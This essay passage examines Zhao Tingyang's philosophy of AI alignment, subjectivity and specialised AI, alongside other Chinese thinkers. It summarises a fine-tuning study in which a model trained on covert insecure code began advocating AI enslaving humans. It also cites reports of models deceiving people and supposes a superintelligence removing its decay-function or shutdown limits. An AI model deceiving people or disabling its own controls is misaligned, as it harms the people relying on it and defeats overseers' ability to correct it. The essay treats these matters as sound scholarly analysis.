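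Zhao illustrates this with the Monkey King from the novel *Journey to the West*, a nearly indestructible immortal who runs riot in heaven. The gods still thought him dangerous after his imprisonment under a mountain, and he stopped being a threat only when he became a Buddha. Zhao concludes that creating our own Monkey King would be reckless. But the novel also describes how he became a Buddha. He spent years escorting a monk to fetch scriptures, wearing a gold band that tightened painfully around his head whenever the monk recited a spell, and the band vanished when he attained Buddhahood. Alignment researchers could use the same story to support moral education under supervision.

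A mind without preferences might also do nothing, since acting means choosing one outcome over another. Zhao counts free choice as part of self-consciousness, so it is hard to see how a super-AI could have free will and no preferences. He also can't consistently say both that it would delete a moral code to gain more freedom and that it might want nothing.

Xia gives a more practical version of this objection, based on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and an example from Daniel Dennett. A robot has to fetch a battery from a room with a time bomb. The battery and the bomb are on the same trolley, so the robot pulls out both. A second robot tries to work out all the consequences of its actions, including changes in the colour of the room, and is still calculating when the bomb explodes. A third tries to sort the relevant consequences from the irrelevant ones and also runs out of time. Dreyfus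 thought humans avoid this problem because their bodily needs make some things matter to them.

Today's language-model agents often pick out what matters in a long task without having a body, so Dreyfus was too pessimistic about machines. But their training rewarded some results over others, and their instructions give them a goal, and together these partly serve as preferences. A machine with no values of its own could still pursue a goal it was given, with no concern for what it destroyed in the process. In Bostrom's well-known example, an AI told to make paper clips turns all available resources into them and kills everyone, without any cruelty or prejudice.

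### The talk of June 2025

Zhao returned to the subject at the Tsinghua forum on 23 June 2025. Li reports that he began by asking whether AI needs to be aligned with humans at all. He said that humans had done all the bad things on earth, and that no other creature had done anything bad beyond its biological needs. He argued that AI should be safe as long as people don't incite it to crime, but that an AI aligned with human values could become dangerous by imitating them. He thought aligning AI's intelligence with ours was less dangerous than aligning its values. He also saw little use in AI ethics, because people often forget what is right when there is money to be made. For him, the important question was whether humans could keep control.

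The Shanghai news site The Paper printed an edited text on 4 July. In a passage that nfultz (2026) posted in English, Zhao says that aligning AI with human nature and values carries "a risk of human species suicide". He describes human nature as selfish, greedy and cruel. He says AI has no selfish genes, so it is closer than people are to the old Confucian idea of a nature that is good from the start. Bertrand (2026) quotes a milder version in *What's left for us after AI?*, in which making AI share our values "may very well be a suicidal mistake".

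This argument differs from the one about the virus. In 2021 Zhao said that a super-AI would discard human values, but in 2025 he feared that AI would keep them. He could hold both views if he meant that AI picks up human vices while it is still a tool and discards human morals once it becomes a subject. But then he would need to explain why it would discard the morals but keep the vices.

Experiments give some support to the fear of imitation. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm*, point to a 2025 study by Jan Betley and colleagues, who trained an apparently well-aligned language model on examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user about them. Afterwards the model sometimes gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and said that AI should enslave humans. This didn't happen when the user in the training examples asked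 for insecure code for a computer security class. The model had apparently learned something about the character of whoever would write such code without being asked, as well as how to write it.

Zhao's remedy is hard to apply to language models, because they have no innocent nature for alignment to corrupt. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including lies and threats, before anyone tries to align them. In alignment training, developers try to select from that material the values that people would defend on reflection, such as honesty. They don't aim for a machine that behaves like the average person. Bostrom proposed having an AI use people's behaviour, culture and psychology to work out what they would collectively want, instead of copying what they do. Developers may choose the wrong values or fail to instil the right ones, but Zhao's list of human vices doesn't show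 that either failure is inevitable.

His low opinion of humans also makes his trust in control puzzling. If people are the most dangerous species, it is frightening to give them a powerful machine that obeys them and has no values of its own. It would help a terrorist as readily as a doctor, while a machine with some moral values might refuse the terrorist. Zhao's answer has to be political, since he needs the Tianxia system to restrain the people who control the machine. Until such a system exists, he has given no good reason to prefer an obedient machine to one that can refuse.

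Yao, speaking at the same forum, called alignment urgent and reported that some models could already deceive people. He described two approaches. One uses game theory to align an AI's behaviour with human interests. In the other, which he thought more reliable, people would design general AI to be provably safe at every step and build no system that could go wrong. This is close to Zhao's fourth condition, although Yao would allow any system proven safe.

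### Symbiosis and reverse alignment

Other Chinese writers share Zhao's doubts about one-way alignment without giving up on shared values. Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the forum that humans and superintelligence should align with each other and that human values need to evolve. He also thought a superintelligence might become a Buddha, by which he meant an extremely altruistic being, not one free of all values. But he warned that if people asked a superintelligence to protect them as its creators, it might reply that it sees them as they see ants, which they have never protected.

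Xia calls his version "value symbiosis". He argues that no one can write all of human common sense into a machine, so a machine that really understood the world would need a vulnerable body and would develop values of its own. He thinks humans should then live with it on two principles. The first is mutual benefit, which means that each side does well only if the other does. The second is mutual recognition, which means that each accepts that the other has value in itself and not only as a tool. Xia adds this second principle because people fight over beliefs and status as well as resources.

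Xia would therefore build almost exactly what Zhao wants to forbid, a machine with needs and something to lose. Xia presents his principles as rules for designing AI, but if the machine forms its own values, its designers can't ensure that it will recognise anyone. He would keep it dependent by not letting it become more general than humans or produce everything it needs, a restriction on ability much like Zhao's "flawed intelligence".

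Sun and Wang worry that "reverse value alignment" is already under way, with people gradually adopting the values of their machines. At first people accept systems that only appear to be aligned. Then they hand over more of their judgement and learn to phrase their thoughts in the way a chatbot handles best. Eventually they come to see whatever a computer can't calculate as unimportant. The account is more a warning than a finding, but it challenges Zhao's view that the danger lies in self-consciousness, because people could stop making their own rules even if no machine became a subject that wanted to make them instead.

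They propose treating humans and AI as two subjects, at least in theory, and building limits into the AI. They would cap its computing power, data, abilities and social influence, and limit its lifespan with a "decay function" that reduces its performance until it stops working. If its performance halved every year, for example, it would be down to an eighth after three years. The decay function would disable the AI more slowly than Zhao's bomb, but a superintelligence would have the same reasons to remove it. It is also hard to reconcile with treating the AI as an equal. The cap on computing power is more promising, because people can enforce it from outside by controlling the chips and the electricity, without the AI's cooperation. Rival states would still have to agree on the cap.

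## From 2023 to 2026: two kinds of subject, and a call for specialised AI only

Zhao's first book on AI came out in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. Over the next four years, his view of how machines think changed far more than his view of what makes them dangerous.

### What language models changed

Empiricists think nearly all knowledge depends on experience, while apriorists think the mind can establish some truths, such as those of mathematics, without observing anything. Zhao says nine in ten people who like philosophy side with the apriorists. In the interview on 中国军网, though, he admits "we" underestimated empiricism. One person gathers too little data and calculates too slowly to show what learning from experience can do, and AI has removed both limits.

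He describes machine thinking in three steps and connects each with a mathematician. The first step is compression, for which he turns to Andrey Kolmogorov, who measured the complexity of a text or a list of numbers *x* like this:

K(*x*) = length of the shortest program that prints *x*

For Zhao, understanding a thing means finding its structure, which gives its most economical description. A few lines of code can print a million digits of pi, so those digits have a short description, but a million coin tosses almost certainly have none much shorter than the full list of results. Zhao thinks that language models understand how words relate to one another without knowing what the words refer to, and that they already speak more correctly than at least 95% of people.

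The second step is prediction. In a Markov chain, named after Andrey Markov, the present state contains everything that matters for the next one:

P(next state | whole history) = P(next state | present state)

Snakes and ladders works this way, since a player's next square depends on the dice and her current square, not on how she got there. A language model fits the description only if its "present state" includes all the text in its context window, which may be many thousands of words long. Zhao allows for this when he says the machine turns all its data into present data.

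Correction comes last, through the rule of Thomas Bayes for revising a belief H in the light of evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

If a coin seems equally likely to be fair or two-headed, one toss that lands heads raises the probability that it is two-headed from 1/2 to 2/3, and five heads in a row raise it to 32/33, or about 97%. Zhao compares this updating to a gambler adjusting his bets over endless rounds. According to a Chinese proverb, every fall into a pit brings one gain in wit. Zhao thinks that at this rate people wouldn't learn much in ten thousand years, while a machine might fall a hundred million times in a day.

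This is quite a good sketch of how language models learn. Compression and prediction are even more closely related than he suggests. If a model gives the correct next word a probability *p*, a computer can store that word in −log₂ *p* bits. A word with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a word with probability 1/1024 takes ten, so better prediction means better compression. The Bayesian step is less exact, because developers train a model by repeatedly making small changes to its billions of internal numbers that reduce its errors, and the model doesn't keep a list of hypotheses with a probability for each.

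Zhao also says that AI cannot deduce, and that with unlimited data its learning from experience comes ever closer to the human ability to establish necessary truths. He thinks this explains why AI has solved mathematical problems that people could not. But no amount of experience constitutes a proof. A formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many prime numbers lie below a given number, and its estimate is too high for every number anyone has checked. A Bayesian who learned only from those cases would be almost certain that it is always too high. John Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is too low for infinitely many numbers, although the first of them may have more than 300 digits. However Alpöge and Claude came up with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Williams reported in November 2026, each step is a deduction that a computer has checked. Learning from experience may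 well explain how a machine finds its proofs, but it may also explain how human mathematicians find theirs.

### What AI still lacks

Zhao has thus granted machines much of what he used to deny them, and his argument now depends more on reflexivity. He told Chen Xue that the "singularity", the point after which human affairs can't go on as before, comes when a machine mind becomes able to examine itself. Without that ability, he says, no amount of computing power would count as a singularity.

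Of the four capacities in Zhao's formula for subjectivity, AI has made the most obvious progress on systematic knowledge, since it can now explain and prove things within a system. He says it still lacks at least reflexivity and the ability to pose new problems or concepts. He calls AI's poems and paintings "creative performance". In his terms, rearranging known material is only "work", while real creation makes something out of nothing. He adds that most human thinking is also work, so people have no right to laugh at AI.

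This standard may be too high for anyone. Gutenberg combined a screw press with movable metal type, and most people would call the result an invention. If new combinations don't count, few human inventions qualify. If some do, Zhao needs to explain which, and why a machine could not produce them. Reflexivity is just as hard to test from outside, because a chatbot will criticise the rules of chess or its own last answer when asked. Zhao could reply that the chatbot is rearranging criticisms people have already written, but students usually do the same when they first learn to criticise.

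Zhao now has a more concrete idea of what language models lack. A language model is like someone who has intercepted a coded message without the codebook, and who can work out how the signs relate to one another but not what world they describe. A world model that perceived things for itself would in effect write its own codebook, and might develop its own language of experience. It could then translate human experience without having that experience itself. In 2019 Zhao imagined a machine that invented an all-purpose language, and he now has a plausible account of where such a language might come from.

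### Two kinds of subject

If a machine became reflexive, Zhao expects the world would have two kinds of subject, or perhaps several. He calls this "bi-subjectivity". He thinks AI probably won't exterminate humans, because it needs them. All its material currently comes from human thought and information, and although world models will generate some of their own, he expects the human material to remain the best. An AI that killed everyone would lose its richest source of things to think about and would be "bored to death". He traces the fear of extermination to an old dread of demons and monsters.

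Zhao used to hope for an AI without desires. Such an AI could not be bored, but it would also have no motive of its own to kill anyone, so this hope doesn't flatly contradict the boredom argument. But that argument is reassuring only about an AI that wants something, and Zhao has argued that such an AI would also want power.

The argument also conflicts with his formula. A full subject is creative, and for Zhao creation means making something out of nothing, so a super-AI should be able to keep itself interested. He could reply that even creative people want company because others surprise them, but his own account allows for several artificial subjects, which could surprise one another. Even an AI that did want human company might need only a few thousand people rather than eight billion, much as a zoo maintains a species with a small population.

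Zhao thinks the more likely loss is a "future without futurity", in which people would live on but nothing they did would produce anything new. He calls this the real end of history, and he warns that a subjectivity higher than ours would reduce people to animals. This is hard to reconcile with the boredom argument, because a bored AI that valued human novelty would have reason to keep people inventing. It is also unclear why he calls the result *bi*-subjectivity. If a subject makes the rules it lives by and humans have been reduced to animals, only one kind of subject is left.

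Wang and Ma expect more from living alongside other minds. In what they call a single-intelligence society, each new kind of intelligence destroys and replaces the last, so one side's gain is the other's loss. They want people to move to a society of many intelligences, where all sides can gain. They list nine possible kinds of member, including enhanced humans, swarms of machines and beings that exist only in virtual worlds. To get there, people would have to give up the principle that AI may only obey. Wang and Ma would also give machines compassion, which is the sort of inner life that Zhao thinks makes them dangerous.

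Wang and Ma argue that AI could have moral standing on the same basis as humans. Following the philosopher John Searle, they treat such standing as a status that exists because people declare it, as they do with money or marriage. A self-conscious AI could make the same declaration. But in Searle's theory a declaration works only if others accept it, so a strong AI could also refuse to accept ours. Their game theory also needs more detail. They want mutual benefit, but they don't show what would make a much stronger partner share. If cooperation raises the total to be shared from 10 to 100 but humans end up with 1, they may still be worse off than before.

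They are more persuasive about human pride. They compare losing our place as the only higher intelligence to the shock of Darwin's theory of evolution, which people survived with their political institutions and culture intact. Zhao would answer that Darwin changed what people believed about themselves but left them in charge.

### From users to suppliers

In the interview Zhao also describes how people could lose this position without any machine becoming conscious. Technology starts out as a tool. When it grows into a system that runs people's lives, they become its users, and the final danger is that they become its suppliers. Language models already depend on text and ratings from people who often don't think of themselves as suppliers. In the boredom argument, people survive because they are useful to AI as a source of material, which is the same relationship Zhao describes as a danger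 here.

In 2021, before ChatGPT, Zhao worried less about unemployment than about people losing the experience of work itself. Earlier technological revolutions had created new jobs to replace the old ones. But if AI takes over labour and most dealings with other people, he argued, only entertainment remains, and people soon tire of it. He agrees with Marx that labour is the human essence, since it seems to be the one thing people can do for ever without getting bored. When AI also provides every service, people no longer need one another or feel needed, so they lose interest in each other and live in comfort without purpose. One of the older essays in Zhao's English book is titled "Good Things Can Be More Deadly Than Bad Things", and Bertrand quotes his warning that "humanity may die of all the good things AI creates".

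The point about labour is weak. Plenty of people find their jobs boring, and chess players carried on playing after computers beat them. Being needed matters more, because a hobby doesn't make anyone else depend on you. But people don't value their friends mainly for services that a machine could do better. Bertrand mentions an old Daoist story about a tree that survived because its wood was useless, and asks whether a person's worth has to depend on being useful. This is a good reply to the fear of being worthless, but a weaker one to worries about power, since the tree had no say in what the carpenters did.

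Liu Yongmou, a philosopher of technology at Renmin University in Beijing, goes further than Zhao. Bertrand quotes him as saying that the biggest problem is humans becoming like machines, which matters more than machines becoming like humans. Bertrand connects this with a gardener in the *Zhuangzi* who carries water to his vegetables jar by jar. The gardener refuses a visitor's offer of a labour-saving device because people who use machines acquire a "machine-heart", a mind that is always calculating. Zhao already sees some decline of this sort, and says that modern life has cut people off from direct experience and made them less sensitive to problems and less creative. If Liu is right, a ban on conscious machines would not address the main problem.

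One of the English book's two political forecasts is that a new despotism, in which "service is power", is very likely. The phrase suggests rulers who control people through essential services. A company that ran a city's payments, clinics and schools, for example, could punish a critic by closing her account. People might still feel free in daily life, as they might under the small ruling group Zhao feared in 2021. This new despotism would need human rulers and obedient machines, but not super-AI.

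Zhao puts the chance of civilisational regression at under 50%. That could mean 1% or 49%, and he gives no date or definition of regression, so nobody could tell whether he was right. His forecast of despotism is more useful, because people can watch for it by asking how easily they could refuse a service or switch to a competitor.

### Specialised AI only

Zhao's advice follows from his account of subjectivity. He says people should not develop creativity or reflexivity in AI. They should build only specialised AI and remain the leaders and decision-makers, since otherwise they will become useless. Unlike the Gödel bomb, this plan doesn't require anyone to control a super-AI after it exists. Avoiding all general systems also makes sense if, as Zhao says, humans don't know how their own reflexivity arises and so might create it in a machine by accident.

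Limiting AI to specialised systems is difficult because people already use general ones widely. Zhu Konglin, a professor of AI at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told the People's Daily Overseas Edition that models and agents now write plans on their own, make first medical assessments, take part in company decisions and operate devices (*当机器开始思考，人类如何与之相处？*, roughly "When machines begin to think, how should humans live with them?", 2026). In the same article, Li Dehao, who directs a digital-industry institute in Guangdong, says some businesses give agents long-term goals, such as running independently and continuing to bring in income.

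A rule against general AI would also be hard to state. Zhao defines general AI as the ability to manage other abilities. Suppose a hospital has one system that reads scans, another that schedules operations and a third that orders drugs, all safely specialised. Someone adds a program that passes results between them and decides what to do next. That program does the job of general AI, and a competent engineer could build a simple version in an afternoon. A ban would have to cover the connections between systems as well as the systems.

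Yang Qingfeng offers some support for drawing a line. He denies that AI develops smoothly from narrow to general to super, and compares its development to a rock that has cracked but not yet split. One crack lies between tools and agents, and a later one appears when AI becomes a subject of knowledge. If he is right, the stages differ in kind. But AI has already crossed from tool to agent, so Zhao would be asking people to give up agents they already have.

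Creativity also poses a problem for Zhao's proposal. He wants specialised AI to become extremely strong in fields such as mathematics, where some of the best work consists of new concepts. He could leave those to humans and let machines write the proofs, which would be workable, but a laboratory that also let its machines choose the problems might well overtake one that didn't.

It is easier to require that humans make the decisions than to ensure that they do. An official who has to approve 240 machine recommendations in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each, and will soon approve nearly all of them. The forecast of despotism also raises the question of which humans decide, since specialised systems for payments and surveillance would serve a despot well.

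Zhao's Tianxia authority doesn't exist, so for now states would have to keep AI specialised. Chinese official writing shares his aim. Yang Jianlei (2026), in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (roughly, "The stronger AI gets, what do we need more?"), written for the Communist Party theory magazine *Red Flag Manuscripts*, describes AI as a tool of production without a will or moral responsibility of its own. He concludes that China should use it throughout the economy, including in robots that perceive, plan and act. On this view AI can only ever be a tool, so there is no reason to limit development to specialised AI.

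The philosopher Tong Shijun (2026) also wants AI to be an assistant or at most an agent, never a master. In *人工智能时代，是人类尊严的挑战时刻，也是彰显时刻* (roughly, "The age of AI challenges human dignity and also displays it"), he cites an article by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt on how China restrains particular uses of AI. After driverless taxis caused a traffic jam in Wuhan in April 2026, the government stopped issuing new self-driving licences. A determined state can therefore act quickly on a visible problem, but rivalry between states makes a general ban harder. Tong recalls that when a reporter asked US vice-president JD Vance in 2025 whether his government could pause an AI that had got out of control, Vance said he didn't know and asked whether China would pause as well.

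China's general AI law is still being drafted. *中国人工智能立法* (2026, roughly "China's AI legislation"), in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, argues against starting with strict, comprehensive rules and recommends matching a system's abilities and intelligence to its task. This is probably the most practical version of Zhao's idea, because a regulator could ask why a system that schedules surgery needs access to the hospital's bank account without first defining what a subject is.

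Zhao's own view of technology counts against his proposal. He says that nothing can hold back inventions that save people effort, and general AI saves more effort than a collection of specialised systems that people have to choose between and coordinate. He does call his plan a guess at the *best* form of cooperation, so he may expect people to ignore it. Yet his English book offers "verb philosophy", which starts from action and change instead of things, as a possible key to advanced world models, and he lists a world model as one of the three components of general AI. He lectured on verb-based thinking for the Berggruen Institute in March 2025.

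But he is too pessimistic about what people can stop. CFC gases made refrigerators and spray cans cheap and convenient, yet governments agreed in 1987 to phase them down because they were destroying the ozone layer. Manufacturers could find substitutes that worked nearly as well, which helped. Specialised AI would also have to work nearly as well as what it replaced. It looks more likely to replace reflexive AI than general AI, because few customers want a machine that questions whether their goals are worth pursuing, while almost everyone wants one that can do the whole job.
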